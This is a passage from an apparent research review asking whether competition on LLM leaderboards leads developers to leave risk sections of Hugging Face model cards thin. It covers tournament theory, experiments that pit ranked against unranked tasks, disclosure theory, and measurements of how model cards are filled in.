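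With rewards of this kind, the theory therefore predicts thin documentation for models bunched near the top, but not for a leader far ahead of them. Such a leader would document less only if another point were valuable even when it didn't change the ranking, for example because a bigger lead impressed users more.

Raman and colleagues matched Arena scores with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the matched traffic. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) also notes that rank correlates with commercial adoption. So rewards are larger near the top, but this doesn't establish how much another point would earn. People may choose these models because they are good, and might have chosen them without a leaderboard. OpenRouter also handles only part of all AI use, and its customers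 may differ from the people who download open models from Hugging Face.

Both the value of a point and the number of points a unit of effort produces affect m. Points may be harder to gain near the top. Raman and colleagues found that a developer's new model improved more in the categories where the developer had been further behind the best rival. Each extra 10 points of deficit was associated with about 4.8 more points of improvement, and the relationship was strongest among weaker models. If a leader gets half as many points from a week's work as a laggard does, each point must be worth more than twice as much to the leader for m to be larger at the top.

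The operator can influence how many points effort produces. Chen and colleagues analyze tune-before-test, in which the operator gives every model the same extra training on the subject of the test before scoring it. This training uses up the easy gains. In their case study, after 3,000 steps of it, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. In the worked example, tune-before-test would push m close to zero, and both developers could then write the full unit of documentation.

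Risk aversion can also make leaders work harder than laggards. Franckx and colleagues include it in their model, although they don't use it to compare the two. A contestant's income is least predictable when the chance of winning is even. By working harder, a leader moves closer to a certain win, while a laggard moves closer to an even chance. Risk aversion therefore gives the leader an extra reason to work on the score and the laggard a reason to hold back. Adding mild risk aversion to the worked example (a coefficient of 0.05 in Franckx and colleagues' formula) leaves the leader's documentation at about 0.85 at a gap of 2, but raises the laggard's to about 0.94.

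High scorers can also document less without knowing that they are ahead. Suppose two developers start level, but one values first place at 6 and the other at 4. With the other numbers unchanged, the keener developer writes 0.56 units of documentation and the other writes 0.82. The keener developer also has about a 60% chance of finishing first, so the higher score will tend to come with thinner documentation, even though neither developer responded to a lead. The same happens if one developer finds it easier to raise scores, because it will do more of that work and have less time for the card.

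### When laggards document less

The prediction that a developer puts more effort into documentation when it stops working on its score assumes that it keeps working on the model. A developer that is badly behind may abandon the whole project, including the model card.

Suppose each developer in the worked example could abandon its model for another project worth 1 unit, giving up the prize and any benefit from documentation. At a gap of 2, continuing is worth about 1.27 to the laggard, so it stays. Once the gap passes about 2.8, continuing is worth less than 1 and the laggard leaves. Its documentation then falls from one unit to zero, while the leader's stays at one unit. The abandoned model may remain on the leaderboard for years with an empty risk section.

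*Chasing Contests* (2024) describes a race in which the decision to give up depends on the time left as well as the distance behind. The leader needs one more breakthrough to win and the chaser needs two. The chaser starts work immediately but stops before the deadline if it has had no breakthrough, because it is then unlikely to get two in time. The leader tends to put off unpleasant work, so it waits and then works without a break until the contest ends. If contest work and documentation are substitutes for the leader, it would have more time for a model card early in the contest than late. Developers in the same position could therefore produce quite different cards depending on when they wrote them.

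Laggards can also document less than leaders even if they don't quit. If a leader eases off on its score, as the retailers did, while a laggard with a realistic chance keeps working on its own, the leader has more time for the model card. Prize thresholds can have the same effect, since a contestant just below the last prize place has the least time for other work if the tasks are substitutes.

Developers may also differ in b. The developer of a popular model might gain more from warning its users, or lose more by admitting a risk. Either would change how much it writes, even if its rank had no effect on its effort.

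### Assumptions and predicted patterns

Except in the last row, developers gain equally from each unit of documentation.

| Assumptions | Predicted pattern | Must developers know where they stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks are substitutes; one prize; equal costs | Least documentation in a tight race; leader and laggard write the same amount | Yes |
| Neither task makes the other harder or easier; nobody quits | The race has no effect on documentation | No |
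| Tasks are complements; one prize; equal costs | Most documentation in a tight race; leader and laggard write the same amount | Yes |
| Tasks are substitutes; ranked effort earns most near the top | Developers near the top document less than those far below | Yes |
| Tasks are substitutes; developers dislike risk | Leaders document less | Yes |
| Tasks are substitutes; some developers care more about rank or find scoring easier | High scorers document less | No |
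| Tasks are substitutes; leaders ease off while laggards keep trying | Leaders document more | Yes |
| Laggards abandon the whole project | Laggards document less | Yes |
| Documentation is worth more to some developers than to others | Those who gain more from it write more, wherever they rank | No |

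## Experiments with one ranked task and one unranked task

Under some of the predictions for documentation, leaders shift effort from the ranked task to the unranked one, and under others, laggards do. The closest test is *Monetary and social incentives in multi-tasking* (Stefan, Huber and colleagues, 2023), in which finance professionals chose between earning money for themselves, which improved their rank, and earning money for vaccines, which did not. After seeing their ranks, leaders shifted effort towards the vaccines and laggards shifted it away. Stefan and colleagues call this the ranking substitution effect. It seems to contradict the finding that high scorers on the Open LLM Leaderboard documented risks less often, but the evidence for the effect is modest, and the two results measure different things.

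### Puzzles for pay or for vaccines

The 286 participants were fund managers, private bankers, traders and others in finance from several EU countries, and 90% of them were men. They solved puzzles from an intelligence test, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which the solver picks the missing piece of a geometric pattern. Before seeing each puzzle, participants chose whether to solve it for UNICEF or for themselves. A correct answer for UNICEF sent the charity €10 for measles vaccine. A correct answer for themselves earned participants €5, €10 or €15, depending on their randomly assigned group.

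Each participant played four two-minute periods. In one pair of periods, participants saw their rank at the end of each period. In the other pair, they saw only how many puzzles they had solved for each purpose. The order of the two pairs was random.

The rank depended only on puzzles solved for pay. It compared each participant with 12 other finance professionals, who had taken an earlier version of the test in which they could work only for themselves. Nobody else saw the rank, it carried no prize, and scores reset after each period. Tournament theory's usual reason for a leader to ease off, that the prize is already fairly safe, therefore didn't apply. Any response to the ranking had to come from how participants felt about their rank.

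People solved only a few puzzles in two minutes, so one puzzle could change their rank a lot. A participant who solved four puzzles for pay placed second, and one who solved three placed seventh. Stefan and colleagues treated anyone in first or second place as ahead and everyone else as behind.

### The ranking substitution effect

On average, showing the ranking made no clear difference. The share of correct answers that participants gave for their own pay rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the total number of puzzles they solved over two periods fell by 0.16. Both changes are small enough to be chance. The size of the payment made no clear difference either. But participants who rated the vaccine donation one standard deviation more important gave a smaller share of their correct answers for their own pay, by 26 percentage points.

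An average near zero could hide leaders and laggards moving in opposite directions, so Stefan and colleagues looked at how each participant's share changed between the first and second period of a pair. Leaders did move towards vaccines and laggards towards pay, but this could have happened without a ranking. If a participant worked only for pay in the first period, their share was already 100% and could only fall, while the share of someone who worked only for UNICEF could only rise. Luck would have a similar effect, since someone who happened to solve an unusual number of puzzles for pay would probably solve fewer the next time.

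In the periods without a ranking, the change towards pay was 0.164 larger among people with low scores than among people with high scores, so that much of the difference would have happened anyway. When participants could see their ranks, the difference grew by 0.143, to about 0.31, and only this increase is evidence that the ranking mattered.

These figures are relative changes, so the 0.143 is not a shift of 14 percentage points. Going from half of one's answers to three quarters, for example, counts as 0.5. For someone who started at zero, Stefan and colleagues used the second-period share itself.

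The estimate of 0.143 is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.072 and a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.28. Leaders account for 0.082 of it, which is how much more they moved towards vaccines when they saw the ranking, and laggards account for the other 0.061. The leaders' figure is not statistically significant by itself, so the experiment is better evidence that leaders and laggards responded differently than that leaders moved towards vaccines.

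The working-paper version, *Monetary and Social Incentives in Multi-Tasking* (Stefan, Huber and colleagues, 2020, updated January 2023), breaks the result down by rank. The table shows how far each group moved towards pay, relative to people who had solved five or more puzzles for themselves. Negative numbers mean a relative move towards vaccines.

| Puzzles solved for pay in the first period | Corresponding rank | Change when ranks were hidden | Change when ranks were shown |
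|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1st | 0 (baseline) | 0 (baseline) |
| 4 | 2nd | −0.029 | −0.258 |
| 3 | 7th | −0.097 | −0.005 |
| 2 | 9th | 0.019 | −0.087 |
| 0 or 1 | 12th | 0.342 | 0.396 |

People in the lowest group moved strongly towards pay, but they moved almost as strongly when they could not see a rank. The two columns differ most clearly for second place. People who learned they were second moved towards vaccines much more than people who learned they were first. This resembles the result of Gill and colleagues, whose students worked especially hard after coming first, but the subgroups here are small and the pattern could be due to chance.

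The measured effect comes mostly from the roughly 80 participants who divided their effort between themselves and UNICEF. About 40% of the sample solved puzzles only for themselves, and about 30% only for UNICEF. These participants did the same thing in both periods, so they added nothing to the measured shift, except in a few cases where someone solved no puzzles at all in one period.

Participants saw a ranking at a random time, but their rank depended partly on their own choices. Many laggards were behind because they had been solving puzzles for UNICEF, so their response to a poor rank may be typical of generous people rather than of people who are behind.

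Stefan and colleagues acknowledge that they did no power analysis to calculate beforehand how many participants they would need to detect an effect reliably. They warn that the estimate may be inflated and call for a replication with a much larger sample. In a June 2020 version of the paper, they reported that laggards also increased their total effort and that leaders reduced theirs. In the published article, they find no effect of the ranking on total effort for either group.

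In the first period, participants who rated the donation one standard deviation more important solved about one puzzle fewer for themselves, so those at the top of the ranking tended to care less about the vaccines. They also tended to stay near the top in the second period. Data from a single period would therefore probably show high scorers doing less for UNICEF than low scorers, even while leaders were shifting towards it. Comparing the model cards of high and low scorers on a leaderboard has the same limitation, because it shows how much developers document at one point in time and not how that changes.

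### Balancing a good rank against a good deed

Stefan and colleagues explain the shift as an attempt to balance two motives. Participants may take a high rank as a sign of ability, but also of having kept most of the puzzles for personal gain. Those who ranked poorly want a better rank, while those who ranked well would gain little pride from another good rank and so become more inclined to do something for the vaccines.

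Stefan and colleagues express this in a model where each person chooses an amount of effort for vaccines, a, and an amount for pay, b. Together these cost (a + b)²/2. This is the cost function from the earlier example with two developers, with k set to 1, so that each unit of one task displaces a full unit of the other. A person who does some of both chooses effort so that:

value of one more unit of effort on vaccines = a + b

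pay for one more unit of effort + value of the resulting change in rank = a + b

If each unit of effort on vaccines is worth the same no matter how much the person has already done, the first condition fixes total effort. The ranking can then change only how the person divides that effort between the two tasks, which is consistent with the ranking having no effect on the total.

In the second condition, the value of a better rank can be positive or negative. It is positive for people who have had poor ranks so far, and the ranking works like a pay rise for the ranked task. It turns negative once they have had enough good ranks, and the ranking then works like a pay cut. The model also allows people to do the reverse and concentrate on whichever motive they have satisfied more so far, in which case good ranks would make them want more good ranks. The theory doesn't determine which kind of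 person is more common, so Stefan and colleagues needed the experiment to find out.

The results fit balancing only loosely. If good ranks satisfy people's pride, those in first place should have moved towards vaccines at least as much as those in second, but they did not. Perhaps people who solve five puzzles for themselves don't care much about the vaccines to begin with. Stefan and colleagues also mention other motives that could explain the shift in periods without a ranking, including moral licensing, in which people who have just done something generous feel entitled to be selfish.

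### Rankings that pull effort away from other work

Accounting researchers have studied a similar problem inside firms, where managers often give employees relative performance information, feedback that compares them with their colleagues. Hannan, McPhee and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of relative performance information on performance and effort allocation*, designed an experiment to separate two effects of this feedback. People may work harder, and they may divide their effort among tasks differently from how the firm wants, which the paper calls effort distortion. Both effects appeared, and both were larger when everybody could see the information than when each person saw it privately. The extra effort raised performance, but the distortion could lower it.

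*Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* reports that participants worked for a fixed salary, so they had no financial reason to favor one task. But they did not choose between ranked and unranked work. According to Eichhorn (2016), in *Relative Performance Information and Financial Incentives in Multidimensional Task Settings*, the firm wanted equal effort on the tasks and participants received separate feedback on each. Eichhorn suggests that people who compare badly on one task may protect their self-respect by concentrating on another where they can do well. A developer with a low benchmark score could not do this by writing a good risk section, because no table would rank it against other developers' sections.

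Distortion doesn't always appear when people receive more than one ranking. Eichhorn compared feedback on overall performance alone with feedback that also covered each part of the task, and found no significant difference in how people divided their attention.

The format of the ranking also affects how people divide their effort between tasks. In *The Informativeness of Relative Performance Information and Its Effect on Effort Allocation*, Hannan, McPhee and colleagues (2019) compared cumulative results with results that restarted each period, and exact scores with ranks alone. Cumulative results distorted effort more, and the difference was greater when people could see exact scores. Severe distortion reduced overall performance.

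By this standard, Stefan and colleagues used a particularly mild ranking. Participants saw their ranks privately, didn't see rivals' scores and started afresh every two minutes. The Open LLM Leaderboard published exact scores and kept them on display. If the 2013 and 2019 results apply there, the leaderboard should have drawn developers' attention towards its tests more strongly than the puzzle experiment drew participants' attention towards the ranked task. Those results don't show whether leaders or laggards would be more affected, because Hannan and colleagues measured departure from the firm's preferred division of effort.

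In a field experiment with furniture salespeople, laggards moved away from the ranked task, unlike those in the puzzle experiment, who moved toward it. In *Rank Incentives*, Iwan Barankay told all the salespeople their ranks and then stopped telling some of them, which raised sales by 11%. The salespeople could sell several brands, and those who ranked worse than they had expected switched their effort to other tasks. How people respond to a poor rank may depend on how much they believe they can still improve. In the puzzle experiment, a laggard could rise several places just by solving more puzzles for pay instead of for UNICEF.

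### Contestants who have lost the lead

Suppose Ana leads until mid-December, when Ben overtakes her. She may then behave differently from someone who was behind all along. In *Better to have led and lost than never to have led*, Gutierrez, Obloj and Frank compared former leaders with contestants who were equally far behind but had never led.

The research began with 295 teams of students in 49 business simulations. Each team ran an imaginary company, usually for seven rounds over two days, and saw its rank after every round. Former leaders spent about 3.4 minutes longer on a round than comparable teams, when the average was 86 minutes, and were 16% more likely to work through their break. The ranking combined profit with employee morale and environmental sustainability, so the simulation had no separate, unranked task for former leaders to neglect.

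One such experiment took place at a retail bank. For two months, 164 of its outlets competed to sell personal loans to first-time customers, and everyone at the winning outlets got a week's holiday at a resort. The bank divided the outlets into four groups of 41, with between one and four prizes per group. It measured each outlet against its own past sales and sent all of them the standings every morning. Loans to returning customers didn't count towards the contest, and their bonus was on average only about a tenth of the bonus for a loan to a new customer.

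Outlets that had held a prize position and lost it sold 14% more, by the contest's measure, than comparable outlets that had never held one. The increase was mostly in small loans, which counted as much as large ones and took less work. The same outlets sold fewer loans to returning customers, an estimated drop of 0.33 in the daily sales figures (standard error 0.09). The drop was 0.39 for outlets that had been in a prize position during the past 14 days. For those that had lost it earlier, the drop was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Former leaders therefore seem to have neglected work the contest didn't count for a while, then largely returned to it.

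Gutierrez and colleagues offer two explanations. People who have led may come to see anything less as a loss, and they may be more confident that they can win. Either would make the prize seem more worth pursuing.

Gutierrez and colleagues do not claim that losing the lead caused the extra effort, because outlets did not lose it at random. They did test some alternative explanations. Outlets that had fallen from third place in a group with two prizes, and so had been near the top without ever holding a prize position, showed no increase in effort. Neither did outlets that would have been former leaders if the contest had taken place two months earlier, which makes it less likely that sales were just returning to normal after a bad spell.

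Like the puzzle experiment, the bank results indicate that some people who are behind shift effort away from unranked work. But they compare different kinds of people who are behind, so they don't show what current leaders do. For a leaderboard, they suggest that documentation is most at risk in the weeks after a rival overtakes a developer, particularly if the developer is rushing to release another model.

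### Applying the results to model cards

Stefan and colleagues expect stronger effects where a ranking is public and affects careers. Hannan and colleagues' 2013 experiment supports this, but publicity doesn't always make people work harder. Ashraf (2018) found that workers put in less effort overall when their ranking was public than when it was private, because they did not want to outperform their friends. Open-source developers who collaborate might feel the same reluctance, although few of their competitors on a global leaderboard of thousands of models are friends.

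Publicity may also affect leaders and laggards differently. In the puzzle experiment, UNICEF did not benefit from the puzzles that participants solved for pay, so a high rank could feel selfish. A high benchmark score, however, doesn't show that a developer has skimped on the model card, and the developer may not see any connection between the two. A public lead also brings attention, which gives the leader a reason to keep working on the score. Both make a leading developer less likely to turn to documentation the way the experiment's leaders turned to vaccines.

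Developers also have more time than the participants did. With only two minutes, participants could not solve more puzzles for UNICEF without solving fewer for themselves. A developer with several months can improve a model and still spend an afternoon on its card, even though working days are limited too, as Stefan and colleagues argue. The tasks then compete much less, and k in the two-developer example is closer to zero than to one. In the bank contest, which lasted long enough to be a better guide, the neglect of uncounted loans faded after about two weeks. A developer who skips the risk section during a release could therefore fill it in later, but would have to revise a card that is already public.

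The unranked task is the hardest part of these experiments to apply to model cards. Solving a puzzle for UNICEF took the same skill as solving one for pay, and participants knew exactly how much good it would do. Writing about a model's risks takes different skills from raising its score, and the author may never learn whether a warning helped anybody. It also means publishing faults in one's own work, an embarrassment that donating vaccines or lending to a returning customer doesn't involve. A leader who is happy to do either might therefore still leave the risk section blank.

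## What risk documentation costs and earns its author

How much a developer writes about risks should depend on k and b from the two-developer example, where k is how much documentation interferes with work on the score and b is the value of each unit of documentation to the developer. The evidence suggests that writing a risk section takes little time, but finding out what to put in it can take a lot. It also suggests that b is small for many developers. For some it may be negative, in which case they would leave the section blank however much time they had.

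### Assessing, writing up and reducing a risk

Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. To assess the risk, the developer has to ask the chatbot several hundred medical questions and find someone qualified to grade the answers. Writing up the results might take half an hour. Reducing the risk, perhaps by training the chatbot to refer people to a doctor, could take weeks and might raise or lower the chatbot's benchmark scores.

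Developers can test a model, repair it or document its risks without doing the other two. A company can test and repair a model without telling the public, and a hobbyist can paste in a warning about a model that nobody has tested. Whether the risk section is filled in is therefore poor evidence of whether the developer looked for risks or ignored them.

The distinction also affects what tournament theory predicts. For the writing alone, k should be close to zero. Assessment is a better candidate for effort substitution because it needs people and computing power that could otherwise go into raising the score. Reducing a risk is sometimes a ranked task itself. For instance, training a model to repeat fewer falsehoods could have raised its TruthfulQA score and therefore its place in the first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

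### The time and skill involved

To check the design of its model cards, Hugging Face asked eight people, including two machine learning engineers, a lawyer and a policy manager, which sections were easiest to write. According to Hugging Face's *User Studies*, the section on bias, risks and limitations was the longest and most challenging, and it ranked second among the sections people would read first. In Hugging Face's *Appendix*, one respondent complains that good cards are "time consuming to create". The sample is tiny, though, and only some of the respondents build models.

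A model card can be quick to write. For *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) had a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research write cards for 42 models that had little or no documentation. Each card took 40 minutes on average and ran to about 600 words. That leaves little time for new tests, so 40 minutes is roughly how long it takes to write up what people already know about a model.

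Assessing risks is harder. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the United States and the European Union who had documented generative AI models on Hugging Face or GitHub. One, who works in an academic group, said that model builders often have no training in evaluating harmful output and don't know where to start. The group tried to provoke bad answers by hand, but this couldn't establish how often the model made things up, so the card could give only a general warning. At another developer's company, an ethics team ran the tests and helped write the risk section, the only part of the card that the developers hadn't written themselves.

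Developers may overestimate how hard some risks are to document. One developer considered toxicity and bias "way too hard" to document because they differ between cultures, although Tang and colleagues point to research that has measured them across cultures. Developers tended to run whatever tests were popular and easy to add to their code. For this reason, one tested for gender, race and age bias but skipped hallucinations (false statements that models make up), because few companies reported results for them.

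The interviews also contain a fairly direct case of effort substitution. A developer at a start-up that sells efficient models thought it was technically possible to measure hallucinations and bias, but said the company would work on efficiency first. Efficiency was the result the company could market, although it isn't a leaderboard rank.

### Templates and automatic drafting

To make model cards easier to write, Hugging Face released a template and a tool for creating cards without programming. The tool suggests text for the risk section based on the cards of popular models of the same type.

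Automation has also visibly affected the card's environmental impact section. Liang and colleagues found that about 85% of the 639 cards with this section in October 2022 had text from two programs that train models automatically and write part of the card. The section was becoming more common while most others, including limitations, were becoming rarer, but only 2% of cards had it.

Software can record a model's carbon emissions during training, but most other risks are harder to measure automatically. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that drafts a risk report from a description of the model. It searches 2,672 existing model cards and 649 real incidents for the closest matches, then uses the language model GPT-4o to turn their risks into a standard list. The system links each risk to a likely use of the model, suggests remedies, and prioritizes risks that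 affect several uses or have already caused harm.

Rao and colleagues asked 50 developers to make the case for using a model in hiring, and 74% preferred working with the RiskRAG report over an ordinary model card. RiskRAG makes risk documentation easier to write and can point authors to risks they hadn't considered. But it doesn't test the author's model, so it could list bad medical advice as a risk for a chatbot because similar chatbots have given it, without showing how often this one does.

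### What the risk sections contain

Most model cards with a risk section have nothing substantive in it. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) searched all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 for headings about risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, and found them in 64,116 cards (14%). Of these, 54,448 (about 85%) had no substantive information about risk, and 52,983 of those still had the template's default text asking the author for details. Most of the rest referred readers to another model's card.

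That left 9,668 cards with only 2,672 different risk sections among them, because many sections were copied from other cards. A copied section can still be accurate, since a compressed version of a model probably shares many of the original's risks. But further training can change a model's behavior considerably. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some adapted models were 21 times as likely as the originals to produce toxic content.

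Rao and colleagues compared these results with a snapshot from October 2022, when fewer than one in ten risk sections lacked risk information. By their counts, the share of all model cards with substantive risk text fell from at least 13% in 2022 to about 2% in 2024. The number of such cards rose, but the total grew about fourteenfold. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations whose authors reuse existing text. Unedited copies of Hugging Face's 2022 template probably contributed too.

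Even the substantive sections can be vague. Rao and colleagues counted remarks such as "makes mistakes" as mentions of risk. About 44% of all mentions concerned discrimination and toxic content, 37% technical failures and limitations, and only 4% malicious use. Malicious use accounts for over 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about AI failures. Developers can find technical faults by running the model, but they have to guess how strangers will misuse it. They may also prefer not to publish ideas for misuse.

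These figures matter for any study that compares documentation across models, because counting headings alone would have produced more than six times as many documented models as counting substantive text. The 85% is a weaker guide to how serious competitors behave, because it counts a student's abandoned experiment the same as a model with millions of users. Liang and colleagues report that in 2022 the 43% of models with any card accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

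### Whether fuller cards attract users

Popular models had fuller cards in 2022. Liang and colleagues found a limitations section in 39% of cards for the 100 most-downloaded models, compared with 17% of all cards. This doesn't show that writing about limitations attracts users, because popular models may come from organizations with more staff to write cards. In the journal version of the study, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), organizations documented limitations more thoroughly than individuals did, even when their models had similar numbers of downloads.

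The experiment with the 42 new cards was meant to separate cause from effect. All 42 models were among the 5,000 most downloaded, and their existing cards had at most 100 words. The employee uploaded 26 of the new cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. Liang and colleagues then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

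Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while downloads in the control group did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the control group's 2.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving also fell in the three weeks after the second upload, and the control group had the same holiday. The second batch was small, so a few unusual models could have produced much of its increase.

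Even if the 29% is real, it measures the effect of a whole card. The new cards also explained what the models were for and how to use them, which may have mattered more to users than the warnings. An author might have gained as many downloads with a card that left out the risk section.

A more recent study, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found no link between popularity and documentation among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It measured how deeply each card covered safety by counting keywords from a US government list of AI risks. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts. The developer seemed to matter more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

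The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Liang and colleagues compared the most popular models with all the others, whereas Chae and colleagues compared popular models with one another. Cards could help an obscure model find users but make little difference once a model is well known. Practices also changed between 2022 and 2026, by which time 498 of the top 500 models had some kind of card.

But the keyword count is a rough measure. Chae and colleagues counted any word beginning with "capabilit" towards the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and "availability" towards information security. A card promoting a model's coding capabilities could therefore be counted as discussing weapons. The finding about developers may partly reflect house style, and it rests on charts that group cards by company rather than on a statistical test against popularity. Still,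 a company's routine could plausibly explain a lot, since the same staff may reuse one card format for dozens of models.

### Other rewards for the author

Authors may also hope readers will appreciate the effort. Two developers interviewed by Tang and colleagues had worked on ethical questions and written about them at length, but neither received much response. One said people consider the section good but not necessary. Another developer's users skipped the card and asked for advice on Discord, a chat service. Their experience doesn't fit well with Hugging Face's survey, in which people ranked the risk section second among the sections they would read first. People may overstate their interest in a survey, or read the section without telling its author.

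A good card might save its author work later. *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2025) analyzed 11,278 discussions on Hugging Face to see how better cards could reduce the number of questions people have to answer. This mainly benefits authors who answer their users' questions.

Some people document risks because they care about them. One team in the interviews reported environmental effects systematically because a member had taken charge of the subject. This motive could explain large differences between developers with the same rank, and it would give those who have it a positive b even if no reader ever responded.

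Disclosing risks may also make readers less willing to choose a model. Rao and colleagues gave 115 developers, designers and media professionals a choice between two AI models for a task in the media industry. With RiskRAG reports, participants gave better reasons for their choices and decided more cautiously than with ordinary cards. This is good for users, but a developer may not want cautious readers if a rival's card has no warnings. The experiment didn't test that situation.

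### When naming a risk harms its author

In the theory of voluntary disclosure, the author worries about how readers will use the information, rather than the time it takes to provide it. The theory grew out of work on sellers who know more than their customers and companies that know more than their investors. Its starting point is that staying silent shouldn't help the party that knows more, an idea that Sanford Grossman and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) helped to establish.

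Suppose that every developer has tested its model and can publish a verified safety grade, and that grades from 0 to 100 are equally common. If nobody publishes, users assume that each model would score about 50. Developers with grades above 50 then gain by publishing. Users now assume that the remaining models average 25, so developers with grades above 25 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the lowest grade has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unraveling, but it clearly hasn't happened on Hugging Face.

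Robert Verrecchia offered one explanation in 1983. According to *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015), he argued that a manager who bears a cost from disclosing will publish only results above some threshold. Suppose publishing a grade costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because the details help rivals or attract lawsuits. A developer with a grade of 20 then gets 10 from publishing. Silence is also worth 10, because users know that silent developers have grades between 0 and 20 and assume the midpoint. Developers with grades below 20 would get less than 10 from publishing, so they stay silent.

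If leaders have more to lose from documenting risks, their threshold is higher. If a developer loses 30 points by documenting instead of 10, every developer below 60 stays silent, again assuming that users understand this loss. A leader could therefore document less than a laggard with an equally safe model, even if both had plenty of time. This would also explain why Chakraborti and colleagues found less risk documentation among high scorers, without assuming any difference in effort.

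Ronald Dye's 1985 explanation is that some people have nothing to disclose. *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency* (2021) describes the standard version, in which managers with bad news stay silent and investors cannot distinguish them from managers who have no information. If 90% of developers in the example had tested their models and publishing were free, those with grades below about 24 would stay silent and pass for untested. If only 10% had tested, the threshold would rise to about 49, so almost half of the developers who had tested could safely say nothing. So many sections on Hugging Face are blank that users have little reason to be suspicious of one more.

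However, Dye's model could predict that leaders disclose more. Users probably expect a large laboratory with a top-ranked model to have tested it, and would be more suspicious of its silence than of a hobbyist's. Leaders also lose more by disclosing risks, so they should say less only if that extra loss outweighs the extra suspicion.

Leaders may even keep quiet about good test results. Harbaugh and To (2005) showed that reporting good news can make a person look worse, because the people with the most reason to report it are those who only just qualify. They tested this on university teachers' use of titles such as "Dr" in voicemail greetings and course outlines. A famous developer might feel that listing basic safety checks would make it look like a beginner.

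These disclosure models apply only loosely to model cards. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains that they assume anything a company chooses to disclose is true, for example because an auditor would check it. Hugging Face doesn't audit risk sections, so an author can also write something vague. One developer told Tang and colleagues that his team pasted the same disclaimer into every card to avoid liability. Such a disclaimer takes almost no time to add and reveals nothing about the particular model, so it suits authors who are busy or worried about disclosing risks.

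Some developers interviewed by Tang and colleagues worried about the consequences of documentation. One asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. Another feared that describing appropriate uses could make him responsible for inappropriate ones. Others withheld details of their training data because of copyright or competitors. Tang and colleagues didn't compare developers by rank, so we can't tell from the interviews whether leaders worry more.

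### Telling fear from lack of time

Researchers can't tell from a blank section alone whether its author was too busy or too nervous to fill it in, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about other things researchers could observe.

| Observation | If authors lack time | If authors fear the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody offers to write the section for them | They accept | They refuse, or delete the damaging parts |
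| Other sections that need as much work but contain nothing embarrassing | Also thin | Fuller than the risk section |
| The race eases, but the model keeps its users | They fill in the section | They leave it blank |
| Outside testers find serious faults in some models | Those cards are no emptier than others | Those cards are emptier |

Liang and colleagues' experiment comes close to the first of these tests, because a Hugging Face employee wrote the model cards. A follow-up could check whether the models' owners later removed the warnings. A stronger test would offer owners a choice between a full card and one without a risk section. If high scorers were more likely than low scorers to choose the card without the risk section, lack of time would be a poor explanation for the omission.

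Some evidence on the second test already exists. An evaluation section lets authors show off good results, but like a risk section it requires them to test the model. In Liang and colleagues' 2022 data, authors filled in the evaluation section in 15% of cards, the limitations section in 17%, and the training section, which mostly requires them to recall what they did, in 74%. This suggests that the work of testing deterred authors more than embarrassment did.

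The pattern is slightly different among the 100 most-downloaded models, where 47% of cards had an evaluation section and 39% had one on limitations. These cards were somewhat more likely to include results than weaknesses, but the gap is small, and risks may be harder to assess than performance. Downloads also don't measure leaderboard rank. To find out whether developers of high-scoring models are hiding risks, researchers would need to compare the risk section of their cards with other sections that also take a lot of work to write.

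## The Hugging Face study of leaderboard scores and risk documentation

Chakraborti and colleagues compared the risk sections of high and low scorers among 789 models on the first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard. After allowing for a model's size, its developer and several other characteristics, they found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about half the odds that the model's risks were documented. This is fair evidence that risks were documented less often for high scorers in that sample, but much weaker evidence about leaders, because the study did not record where any developer stood in the ranking when it wrote its card.

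### Selecting the models

On 15 June 2024, Hugging Face hosted 700,072 model repositories. Chakraborti and colleagues excluded those with restricted files and those that showed no sign of being ready to use, such as a button on the model's page that gives visitors code to run it, or a label for the task it performs. That left 456,545 models.

To find risk documentation, the researchers ran a Hugging Face program that checks which sections of a model card the author has filled in, then discarded placeholder text such as "More information needed". In an earlier version of the study, *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024), 21.6% of usable models had a heading about risks, but only 2.2% had substantive text under it.

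*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) looked for standard items of information about almost 98,000 Hugging Face models. It found a risk assessment for 9.8% of them and technical limitations for 16.7%. These figures are higher than the earlier study's, but they don't show that documentation has improved, because the two studies covered different models and defined a filled-in section differently.

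Chakraborti and colleagues counted a model with no card as having no risk documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 67% of models on Hugging Face had a card. Missing cards should matter less on the leaderboard, which later began requiring them.

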